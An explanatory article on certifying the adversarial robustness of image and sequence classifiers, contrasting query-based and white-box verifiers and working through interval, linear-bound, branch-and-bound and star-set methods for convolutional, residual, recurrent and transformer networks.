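# Black-box and white-box robustness certification: why verifiers tied to a network's internals struggle with new architectures

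## What a robustness certificate is and what the certifier may see

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the picture's label. Suppose the network classifies handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and labels one picture "8". Now let every pixel become lighter or darker by at most ε, say 0.1. A robustness certificate is a guarantee that every picture in that range is still labelled "8". Nobody can check this by trying them all, because with the usual 256 brightness levels each pixel has at least 26 permitted values, and 784 such pixels make more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ pictures.

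Researchers began to look for such guarantees because tiny changes to an input, including some that no person would notice, can fool trained networks. Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues showed this independently in 2013, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks. An input altered to fool a network is called an adversarial example. Many of the defences that followed withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger or just better-tuned ones, whereas a certificate has to hold even against attacks that haven't been invented yet.

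### What the guarantee covers

Every certificate covers a perturbation set, which is a region of changed inputs. Most papers use one of two sets. The ℓ∞ set, used in the example above, contains every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. The ℓ2 set contains every picture for which the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes is at most ε. The same ε allows much larger total changes in the ℓ∞ set. With ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 set lets a single pixel change by 0.1, or all 784 by about 0.0036 each, whereas the ℓ∞ set lets all 784 change by 0.1 each, which is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8.

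The label changes when another class overtakes the winner, so the quantity to watch is the margin: the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k at input x, and y for the class that the network predicts at the original input x₀. Then

μ(x) = f_y(x) − max_{k≠y} f_k(x),

and the network is robust at x₀ exactly when the smallest value of μ over the perturbation set is above zero. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, accordingly treat certification as a minimisation problem. A verifier need not find the minimum itself. A lower bound on it will do, provided that the bound is positive.

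A method is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case as robust or not robust. A sound but incomplete method sometimes fails to certify a robust input. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a picture of an 8. A looser verifier could prove only that the score for "8" minus the score for "2" stays above −0.0355, which does not rule out a change of label. A tighter verifier, run on the same picture and network, proved that the difference stays above 0.1793 and showed that the label could not change to any of the other eight digits either.

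Complete verification is computationally hard. Many networks use the ReLU, an operator that returns max(0, t), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For ReLU networks, complete verification is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Li and colleagues also cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete one would certify.

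A verifier can give wrong verdicts even when the mathematics behind it is sound. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) used networks that are robust by construction to expose several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers, and one implementation bug. The 2026 rules of the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, gave 10 points for a correct verdict on an instance (a network, a property to check and a time limit) and deducted 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

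A certified prediction can also be stable without being correct. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, the certificate guarantees only that it makes the same mistake throughout the perturbation set, as Brau and colleagues stress. The usual measure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate.

Some certificates give a weaker guarantee. Li and colleagues call a method deterministic if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and probabilistic if it withholds the certificate from such an input with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

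An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the picture in a direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed one doesn't prove that it is, since a better search might have succeeded. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the share of inputs at which the network is robust, and certificates give a lower bound. On one of the digit networks that Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested, at ε = 0.1, projected gradient descent fooled the network on 10% of the inputs and the tightest verifier certified 88%, so the robust share lies between 88% and 90%. A faster, looser verifier certified only 42% on the same network, which, combined with the attack, would place the share between 42% and 90%.

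### Levels of access

Certification methods differ in how much access to the network they need. The least demanding methods need only queries, which are runs of the network on chosen inputs.

| Access | What the certifier obtains | What this reveals about the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The predicted class | Whether the original class still wins at the queried input |
| Scores | One number per class | Its exact value at the queried input |
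| Gradients | The slope of each score with respect to each pixel | How it responds to very small changes around that input |
| Weights and computation graph | Every operator and every number in it | Enough to bound it over a whole region |

A certifier can approximate a gradient from scores by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 784 extra queries for a 28×28 image of a digit. The gradient, whether approximate or exact, describes only how the network behaves very close to one input.

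The last row differs in kind from the others. A computation graph is the network written as operators joined by the values that pass between them. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, begins with a graph of two operators, the first computing 2x + 1 and the second applying a ReLU. If x ranges from −1 to 1, someone who has the graph can deduce that 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so the output lies between 0 and 3. This proves the bound for every x in the range without running the network. Querying the same network at −1, 0 and 1 returns 0, 1 and 3, which proves nothing about the inputs in between.

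The terms "white-box" and "black-box" come from research on attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines query access as the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidences. In a black-box attack, the attacker has query access and little or no other knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and a "grey-box" attacker falls in between. Access to gradients usually counts as white-box, as in the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), because computing exact gradients normally requires the weights. A white-box verifier doesn't need the training data, because the weights and the computation graph completely determine the network's function.

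A black-box attack needs to find only one bad input, whereas a black-box certifier with the same access has to account for every input it did not query. SobolBox, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, samples inputs, adjusts the promising ones to push the network's output towards its extremes, and checks for violations. Any violation it finds is real. If it finds none, and the range of outputs it has collected excludes one, it reports that the property holds. But that range is only the part of the true range that the search reached, and the tool's description in Ladner and colleagues calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound".

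A proof that an attack will succeed shows that a network is fragile, so it is not a robustness certificate. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) train a small imitation of the target network on the target's answers, attack the imitation, and try the result on the target. They prove that, under assumptions about the imitation, this procedure finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, using only black-box access to the target.

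"Model-agnostic" causes more confusion, because it has two meanings. In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023), it means that the certifier uses only confidence values, not the layers or parameters. For Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, it means that the guarantee does not depend on how the network was trained. Their algorithm still takes the weights as input. It first runs a fast verifier based on linear programming, then passes whatever remains uncertified to a slower, tighter one based on semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. Both verifiers are sound, so a certificate from either is enough.

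Verifiers tend to certify more inputs on networks trained with the same kind of mathematics the verifier uses. The linear verifier certified 82% of inputs on a network trained with a linear method but only 42% on one trained with a semidefinite method. The cascade certified 88% on both. It also cut the average time per input from 329 minutes, for the semidefinite verifier alone, to 59 minutes on the linear-trained network and 191 minutes on the semidefinite-trained one. These gains are useful, but the networks had a single hidden layer of 500 units. The results also don't show whether a new architecture needs new mathematics, because both verifiers in the cascade are white-box.

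### Four kinds of network

An architecture specifies which operators a network's computation graph uses and how they connect. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at each position, so one filter can detect the same pattern anywhere. ReLUs typically follow, and pooling operators merge neighbouring values into one, for instance by keeping the largest.

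A residual network adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so a block that would otherwise compute g(x) computes x + g(x). In the graph, the path splits before the block and rejoins after it.

Recurrent networks process sequences, such as the words of a sentence, one item at a time. Each step uses the same weights to combine the current item with a state vector from the previous step. As Albarghouthi explains, one can unroll this loop into a graph without cycles that has one copy of the step per item, so a longer sentence means a deeper graph.

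A transformer processes all the items in its input (its tokens) together, using an operation called attention. It computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the inner product of every query with every key. For each query, a softmax exponentiates these inner products and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Attention returns for each token the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. Its output is harder to bound than a convolution's because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, whereas a convolution multiplies its inputs by fixed weights.

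### The argument for certifying by queries

A white-box verifier of the common kind works through the graph operator by operator. At each one it applies a bounding rule, a formula that turns bounds on the operator's inputs into sound bounds on its output. The step from "between −1 and 3" to "between 0 and 3" in the small example above was the bounding rule for a ReLU. The case for black-box certification starts here:

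1. A white-box verifier needs a sound bounding rule for every operator in the network and for every way in which the network joins operators.
2. New architectures bring operators, or ways of joining them, that have no good rule yet.
3. Supplying the missing rules takes expert work and time.
4. A certifier that only queries the network needs no such rules.
5. Therefore new architectures are better certified by queries.

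Zhang and colleagues argue along these lines for their query-based tool, DeepAgn.

The following example illustrates the clause about joining operators in premise 1. Suppose a value s between −1 and 1 feeds two ReLUs. One computes max(0, s + 0.5), the other computes max(0, s), and the network subtracts the second from the first. The true difference always lies between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds the ReLUs separately gets 0 to 1.5 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, so it can only bound the difference between −1 and 1.5. The rule for each ReLU is sound and as tight as it can be on its own, but combining the separate bounds ignores the fact that the ReLUs share an input. Troxell and colleagues build hard test cases for verifiers from such pairs.

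Premise 2 depends heavily on the word "good". A sound rule is often easy to find, but a new operator tends to lack a tight one. For example, the outputs of a softmax always lie between 0 and 1, and a verifier may use that as its rule, but the resulting bounds will rarely be tight enough to certify anything.

Some direct evidence supports premise 3. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended certification to convolutional networks by applying a linear bounding technique to each building block: convolution, pooling, batch normalisation (an operator that rescales values inside the network) and residual blocks. The paper on LinSyn, a tool that derives bounds automatically, criticises the need for experts to craft them by hand. Coverage was still uneven in 2026. Among the entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe, the young verifier Bright handled only fully connected and convolutional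 networks with ReLUs, while the library underneath the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also supported recurrent networks and transformers. The effort described in premise 3 is therefore real, but one person's work can spare others from repeating it.

Premise 4 is true as stated, but a query-based certifier may need something in place of the rules, such as an assumption about how fast the scores can change.

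The conclusion follows only if a certificate from queries guarantees as much as one from the weights, a premise the argument leaves unstated. Without it, premises 1 to 4 show only that queries can yield some certificate for a new design, which may be for a weaker claim. NNV, another VNN-COMP entrant, has a mode for larger networks that relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates its bounds on sampled runs. Its developers state that this mode gives only probabilistic guarantees. Randomized smoothing, which treats any network as a black box, certifies a new classifier that takes a majority vote over the original network's answers to many noisy copies of the input, rather than the original network itself. That certificate also holds only up to a chosen level of confidence, and Brau and colleagues point out that a higher level requires more computation.

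## How a white-box verifier works, and where the architecture enters

Bound propagation is the name for the operator-by-operator method that most current white-box verifiers use. A network small enough to work by hand shows the steps. It takes two pixels, p and q, both with brightness 0.5, and ε is 0.2, so each pixel may lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A linear layer computes

s = 2p − 3q + 0.5,

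one ReLU takes s + 0.5, another takes s, and the margin is

μ = max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s) + 0.1.

The two ReLUs are the pair from the previous section. Their difference is never negative, so the margin is always at least 0.1 and the network is robust. Only some of the methods below can prove this.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, carries two numbers for every value in the network, a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound of a linear layer's output, it takes the smallest permitted input wherever the weight is positive and the largest wherever the weight is negative. Here that gives 2(0.3) − 3(0.7) + 0.5 = −1. The opposite choices give the upper bound, 2(0.7) − 3(0.3) + 0.5 = 1. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, write the rule for a whole layer at once. If W is the matrix of weights, b the vector of constants, and the inputs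 lie between x_lo and x_hi, then

z_lo = max(0, W) x_lo + min(0, W) x_hi + b,

z_hi = max(0, W) x_hi + min(0, W) x_lo + b,

where max(0, W) keeps the positive weights and sets the rest to zero, and min(0, W) keeps the negative ones. The ReLU's rule is simpler still. Its output never falls as its input rises, so the verifier applies the ReLU to both bounds.

In the example, s has the same range as in the previous section, so the two ReLUs again range from 0 to 1.5 and from 0 to 1. Taking the lowest value of the first and the highest value of the second gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9, so there is no certificate. The bound is again loose because it treats the ReLUs separately and ignores their shared input. In a deep network, this lost precision builds up from layer to layer.

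### Linear bounds

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that replaces the two numbers with two linear functions. CROWN encloses every ReLU between two straight lines and calculates numbers only after it has expressed the margin in terms of the pixels.

Suppose a ReLU's input t lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is simply t. If u is at most 0, the output is 0. Neither case needs an approximation, and verifiers call such a ReLU stable. An unstable ReLU has l below 0 and u above it, so its input may take either sign. The upper line then joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

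max(0, t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

The lower line runs through the origin, and its slope α may be any number from 0 to 1:

max(0, t) ≥ αt.

This holds for every such α, because αt is at most t when t is positive and at most 0 when t is negative. CROWN chooses the slope that minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2. The best slope is therefore 1 if u is at least |l|, and 0 otherwise.

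Next comes backward substitution. The verifier starts from the formula for the margin and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines, and the sign in front of the ReLU decides which. To bound μ from below, it needs the lower line for the first ReLU, which it adds, and the upper line for the second, which it subtracts. The first has an input between −0.5 and 1.5, so its slope is 1 and its lower line is s + 0.5. The second has an input between −1 and 1, so its upper line is (s + 1)/2. Hence

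μ ≥ (s + 0.5) − (s + 1)/2 + 0.1 = 0.5s + 0.1 = p − 1.5q + 0.35.

The verifier then looks for the worst picture. The expression is smallest at p = 0.3 and q = 0.7, where it equals −0.4. This is still too low for a certificate, but it is much closer than −0.9 because the two ReLUs' shares of s partly cancelled before the verifier minimised the expression.

The last step has a closed form. If backward substitution ends with c·x + d, the minimum over the ℓ∞ set around x₀ is

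c·x₀ + d − ε(|c₁| + |c₂| + …).

For the ℓ2 set, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients replaces the sum in brackets. In the example, the value at the original picture is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5.

Each pair of lines depends on l and u, so the verifier has to bound every ReLU's input before it can bound the margin. It uses the same procedure for both, treating each layer in turn as if it were the output. For m layers of n neurons (a neuron is one number that a layer computes), the work grows as m²n³. To find the largest ε it can certify, the verifier repeats the calculation with larger and smaller values. Zhang, Weng and colleagues report a running time of about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. They compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method for ReLU networks that forces both lines to have the same slope. On a seven-layer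 network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.00134 with Fast-Lin and 0.00169 with CROWN, an increase of 26%.

The area rule is only a rule of thumb, since the smallest area at one ReLU needn't give the best bound on the margin. In the example, a slope of 0.5 for the first ReLU gives μ ≥ 0.5(s + 0.5) − 0.5(s + 1) + 0.1 = −0.15 whatever s is, and no other slope gives a better bound. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a refinement called α-CROWN, which searches for good slopes by gradient descent. The search can stop at any time, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

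CROWN also shows that some operators need little new mathematics. The curves of tanh and the sigmoid, two smooth activation functions, bend upwards left of zero and downwards right of it. If the input is certainly positive, the straight line between the two ends of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above it. If the input is certainly negative, the straight line lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the input may take either sign, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again at or beyond zero, at a point found by a short numerical search. The lower line is the mirror image. Zhang, Weng and colleagues found that such functions added only about 20% to the running time. For a new activation function of one variable, the expert work in premise 3 is therefore finding two lines. Operators that multiply values or combine many of them, as attention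 does, need more work.

### Branch and bound

The example network still has no certificate. Branch and bound gets one by splitting the problem into cases, here by the sign of s, and proving each separately. If s is at least 0, both ReLUs are stable, and the margin is (s + 0.5) − s + 0.1 = 0.6. If s is at most 0, the second ReLU returns 0 and the first returns at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.1. These cases cover every picture, so the margin is always at least 0.1.

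| Method | Lower bound proved for the margin |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.9 |
| Linear bounds, slope from the area rule | −0.4 |
| Linear bounds, best slope | −0.15 |
| One split on the sign of s | 0.1, the true minimum |

Splitting on the signs of unstable ReLUs makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks. Once every unstable ReLU has a fixed sign, the margin is a linear function of the pixels within that case, and a linear program can find its exact minimum. But k unstable ReLUs can require up to 2^k cases, so the verifier needs to choose splits that lead to an answer after few cases, and to bound each case with so little computation that a graphics processor can work on thousands together. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of the sign of a ReLU, which suits networks with few inputs.

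The best tools in VNN-COMP 2026 again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Comparing α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, gives a rough idea of what the splitting contributes. SuperSimple tries an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN, which uses the same library, proved 1,982. Splitting doesn't account for the whole difference, because α,β-CROWN also ran on a graphics processor and has other ways of tightening its bounds.

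Complete verifiers still run out of time on familiar designs. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems on six convolutional networks trained for certifiable robustness. The verifier left 2,994 problems undecided. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% on one network to 14.3% on another, which was a wider version of a network with a 6.6% share. None of the networks contained unusual operators, so a missing rule did not cause the difficulty.

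### Exact solvers and star sets

Before linear bounds became common, researchers used exact solvers on the whole network. The best known, Reluplex, was published by Katz and colleagues in 2017 and extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for solving systems of linear constraints. Reluplex represents each linear layer as a set of linear equations and each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases, then searches through the choices until it finds an adversarial example or rules one out. Other solvers encoded each choice as a 0-or-1 variable.

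The approach works only if every operator consists of finitely many linear pieces, as ReLU and max pooling do. The graph of tanh is curved everywhere, so no finite list of cases turns it into linear equations. Newer versions of branch and bound handle such functions by splitting the input range into shorter intervals. The linear bounds then fit more closely, but a gap always remains between them and the curve, so finitely many splits never make the bound exact as they do with ReLUs.

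Exact solvers were also slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues note that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change for a network with five inputs and 300 neurons. That is the size of the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks on these networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

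Star sets, the main alternative to linear bounds, keep an explicit description of every value the network can reach at a given layer. In the definition that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, give, a star has an anchor c, a list of generators v₁, …, v_m, and a set of linear constraints on coefficients a₁, …, a_m. It contains every point

x = c + a₁v₁ + … + a_m v_m whose coefficients satisfy the constraints.

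For the two-pixel example, the anchor is (0.5, 0.5), the generators are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2), and both coefficients lie between −1 and 1. A linear layer changes the anchor and generators but not the constraints, so the star for s is 0 + 0.4a₁ − 0.6a₂ with the same limits on a₁ and a₂. The result is exact, and every later value uses the same coefficients, which preserves its dependence on the pixels. Cutting a star in two is just as easy. To keep only the points where s is at least 0, the verifier adds the constraint 0.4a₁ − 0.6a₂ ≥ 0. *NNV* (2020) cites the ease of these two operations as the reason to prefer stars to ordinary lists of inequalities.

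At an unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the star and continues with both halves, while the approximate method keeps a single, somewhat larger star. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) proves that exact splitting can turn one star into 2^N at a ReLU layer acting on N values. Stars therefore run into the same obstacle as branch and bound. Computing a numerical value from a star also usually requires solving a linear program. In VNN-COMP 2026, the tools built mainly on stars finished between fifth and eleventh in the main track.

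Stars have the advantage that one representation works for many kinds of data. Tumlin and colleagues extended it to video, volumetric medical scans and graph networks, which process items joined by links, such as the stations of a power grid. The definition of a star stayed the same, but the developers had to write code for each new type of layer, and the star for a graph network also has to include the list of links.

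### Convolution, normalisation and pooling

Convolution is the clearest example of an architecture that required new software but no new bound. Each output of a convolution is a weighted sum of a few pixels, so a convolution is a linear layer, and every method above already covers it. Verifiers needed new software because the layer's matrix is so large. Sliding one 3×3 filter across a 28×28 picture produces 676 outputs, so the full matrix has 676 × 784 = 529,984 entries. Only 6,084 of them are nonzero, and those are copies of the same nine weights.

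Early verifiers built such matrices anyway. *CNN-Cert* avoided this by using the fact that backward substitution through a convolution yields another convolution, so the coefficients can stay in that compact form all the way to the pixels. For an r×r picture, the work then grows with r² instead of r⁶, although it grows faster with the number of layers (m⁶ instead of m²). The paper compared the method with Fast-Lin, which needed each network expressed as ordinary linear layers. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii and times over ten test pictures. The digit networks were trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

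| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CNN-Cert radius | Fast-Lin time | CNN-Cert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0406 | 0.0491 | 9.0 s | 2.3 s |
| Digits, 4 layers, 20 filters | 0.0291 | 0.0340 | 173.4 s | 17.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 5 filters | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 78.0 s | 15.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers, 10 filters | 0.0037 | 0.0042 | 169.3 s | 20.9 s |

The gains in radius and in speed have different causes. The larger radius came entirely from better slopes at the ReLUs. When *CNN-Cert* used Fast-Lin's lines for the ReLUs, its radius on the first network was 0.0406, the same as Fast-Lin's. With CROWN's lines, it likewise reproduced CROWN's certificates, 2.5 to 11.4 times faster. Much of the speed came from not storing zeros. Once the researchers rewrote Fast-Lin to skip them, CNN-Cert's speed advantage on the four networks in the table fell from 4–10 times to 1.5–2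 times.

Batch normalisation looks harder than it is. During training it rescales each value using the mean and variance of the current batch of pictures, so the output for one picture depends on the others. After training the network uses stored averages instead, and the operator becomes

z ↦ γ(z − m)/√(v + δ) + β,

in which every letter except z is a constant. That is a multiplication and a shift, which linear bounds follow without error. A verifier's developer has to recognise the operator and read the right constants from the file, but needs no approximation.

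Max pooling does need an approximation of its own, because it is nonlinear and takes several inputs at once. The bounds have to be planes instead of lines. For two inputs a and b that both lie between 0 and 1, the formulas in *CNN-Cert* give

0.5a + 0.5b ≤ max(a, b) ≤ 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5.

A verifier can also get the upper plane without a special rule by writing max(a, b) as a + max(0, b − a) and applying the ReLU's upper line to b − a. Developers can often build a new operator this way from ones the verifier already supports, though the bounds may be looser than those from a purpose-made rule.

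Loose bounds were a problem with pooling. The paper tested two versions of LeNet, a classic digit-recognition network, one with pooling and one without. The certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without it. Attacks, however, needed a larger average change to fool the version with pooling (0.1705) than the one without (0.1240). An attack can miss the smallest harmful change, so this doesn't prove that the pooled network was more robust, but it suggests that its smaller certified radius was due more to loose bounds than to fragility.

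### A skip connection

Residual networks raise a different issue. Their skip connections, the paths that lead around a block, end in an addition. Addition is linear, and every linear layer already contains it, so there is no new operator to bound. The smallest interesting case is a block that computes −max(0, x), which makes the output

y = x − max(0, x), with x between −1 and 1.

If x is positive, y is 0. If x is negative, y equals x. The true range of y is therefore −1 to 0.

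The verifier now bounds the two branches separately. The skip branch carries x, which lies between −1 and 1, and the other branch subtracts a value between 0 and 1. The lowest total is −1 − 1 = −2 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1, so the interval for y runs from −2 to 1, three times as wide as it should be. The lower end would require x to be −1 on one branch and 1 on the other.

Linear bounds avoid this if they keep both branches in terms of x until the end. With l = −1 and u = 1, the ReLU's upper line is (x + 1)/2. The area rule gives its lower line slope 1, so the lower line is x itself. Subtracting the upper line gives a lower bound on y, and subtracting the lower line gives an upper bound:

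y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2 ≥ −1,

y ≤ x − x = 0.

The result, −1 to 0, is exact, even though neither line matches the ReLU. But if the lower line had slope 0, the upper bound on y would be x, which reaches 1 and so is no tighter than the upper bound from intervals.

When the verifier calculates the lower bound, x gets a coefficient of 1 from the skip branch and −1/2 from the ReLU branch. The verifier has to add these to get 1/2 before it looks for the worst x. In the formulas of *CNN-Cert*, a skip connection only adds an identity matrix to the coefficients that come back through the block.

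That addition is simple on paper but awkward in a program that stores a network as a list of layers, each feeding only the next, because the list has nowhere to record that x goes to two places. LeCates and Wu instead store the network as a graph and count how many later operators use each value. Backward substitution moves past a value only when all of those operators have returned their coefficients. Luna sends its running total of constants back along only one branch, because sending it along both would count it twice where they meet. A skip connection thus adds no operator but breaks a verifier that assumes a simple chain, which is why premise 1 includes the clause about joining operators.

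### Where the architecture enters

A network's design affects bound propagation at three points: the bounding rules, the route through the graph, and the tightness of the result.

The bounding rules are the most visible of these. To add an operator to Luna, a developer has to write an interval rule, a pair of linear bounds, and code that reads the operator from the network's file. Adjustable slopes are optional. The 2026 version covers linear layers, convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, the sigmoid, addition, subtraction and a few operations that only rearrange values. With these it could run 11 of the 16 benchmark sets in the main track of VNN-COMP 2025. Support for an operator can also be partial. Luna has linear bounds for the sigmoid but can't yet adjust their slopes.

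A verifier can have rules for every operation in a network and still be unable to handle the way its layers are connected. nnenum, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, gained what its developers call some support for residual connections only in its 2026 version. Benchmark proposers sometimes reshape networks to fit the verifiers. A two-level lattice network, which combines many small linear functions, has several parallel paths. Because many tools accept only fully connected chains, the benchmark's proposer stacks these paths into wide layers whose weights are mostly zeros. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest of these networks has 67 million parameters for a function of two inputs.

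Tightness is the hardest of the three to predict, because it depends on the whole network and on choices inside the verifier. *CNN-Cert* had every rule it needed for residual networks and handled the joins correctly. On a digit network with two residual blocks, it certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.0197, while attacks needed 0.0348. With four blocks, attacks needed 0.0676, but the certified radius fell to 0.0166, so the ratio between the two grew from 1.8 to 4. Two implementations of the same method can also differ in tightness. LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the library underneath α,β-CROWN, using the same number of optimisation steps. The output bounds were nearly equal on most benchmark sets, but Luna's were about 10% narrower on one whose networks include residual connections. Writing the missing rules for a new architecture therefore guarantees a sound bound on the margin,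 but doesn't guarantee that the bound will be above zero.

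## What recurrent, transformer and state-space networks required

Like transformers, most recurrent networks and many state-space models (sequence networks that carry information forward in a state of fixed size) multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and no linear rule describes such a product exactly. Recurrent and state-space networks also repeat the same step for every item of a sequence, so a small loss of precision in one step can grow with every repetition.

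### Recurrent networks: gates and repetition

A plain recurrent network needs no new bounding rules, because unrolling turns it into an ordinary deep network of weighted sums and ReLUs or tanhs, but the depth of that network makes it hard to verify. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) point out in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* that unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)n neurons, and real applications can run for hundreds of steps.

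Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a popular recurrent design, do need a new rule. They control their memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that a sigmoid, σ, computes from the current item and the previous state, and the network multiplies another value by it. With f, i and o for the gates and z for one more weighted sum, the memory c and the output a at step t are

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t tanh(z_t),

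a_t = o_t tanh(c_t).

Each step therefore contains products such as σ(v)·tanh(z), where both v and z are uncertain. As with max pooling, a verifier has to enclose such a function between planes instead of lines. Horizontal planes always exist. For example, if v and z both lie between −1 and 1, σ(v) lies between 0.27 and 0.73 and tanh(z) between −0.76 and 0.76, so the product lies between −0.56 and 0.56. But horizontal planes, like intervals, discard all dependence on v and z. Tilted planes keep some of it, and backward substitution can then carry it back through the earlier steps to the input.

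*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) used gradient descent to find tilted planes separately for every gate product at every step. The paper tested the method on networks that received each MNIST digit in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, one per step. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii for networks with 32 hidden units, next to the average change an attack needed.

| Steps | Plain network, certified | Plain network, attack | LSTM, certified | LSTM, attack |
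|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

As the number of steps rose from 4 to 14, the certified radius fell by half or more, while the attack needed slightly larger changes. The ratio of the attack's change to the certified radius rose from 13 to 32 for the LSTM. It rose from 13 to 35 for the plain network, which has no gates, so the product rule probably wasn't what made the bounds widen. The planes supplied the missing rule for products, but the problem of length that every recurrent network has remained. The calculation was also slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 digits took about four hours for LSTMs with 4 steps and a day for those with 14.

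Jacoby and colleagues replaced unrolling with an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose the state h starts at 0 and each step replaces it with max(0, h + x), where x lies between −3 and 3. To prove that h cannot reach 16 within five steps, we can use the invariant that h is at most 3(t − 1) before step t. It holds before step 1, when h is 0. If it holds before step t, that step adds at most 3, so h is at most 3t before step t + 1. After five steps h is therefore at most 15. The proof needs only one copy of the network, with t as an extra input, however many steps there are.

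Their tool, RnnVerify, proposes invariants of this linear form and calls an ordinary verifier to check them. On a small network, it resolved a query covering 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that unrolls the network had not finished after 24 hours. The main test used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, sequences of 2 to 20 steps, and changes of at most 0.01 to each input value. Each query tested only whether the runner-up class could overtake the winner. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 queries (67%) and left the rest undecided. It succeeded less often on longer sequences, because a linear invariant lets the bound on the state grow with t while the real state usually stays about the same size. It covered only plain ReLU networks, not LSTMs.

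Zhang and colleagues cited these weaknesses in 2023 as reasons to certify networks by querying them. They wrote that POPQORN needs short sequences and that invariants can leave an approximation error that further work cannot remove. Both criticisms fit the published results. Sound rules for gates had existed since 2019, however, so the criticisms concern the tightness of the bounds and the computation required.

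### Attention: products, softmax and normalisation

Transformers appeared in 2017, and Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, published the first verifier for them three years later. Their starting point was the inner product of a query and a key, which is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so neither can their product. Multiplying it out gives a plane below xy:

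xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The same argument with x − l_x and u_y − y gives a plane above it:

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y.

These formulas replaced the gradient descent that POPQORN used to bound products. A verifier can compute the bounding planes directly, which matters because an attention layer contains many products.

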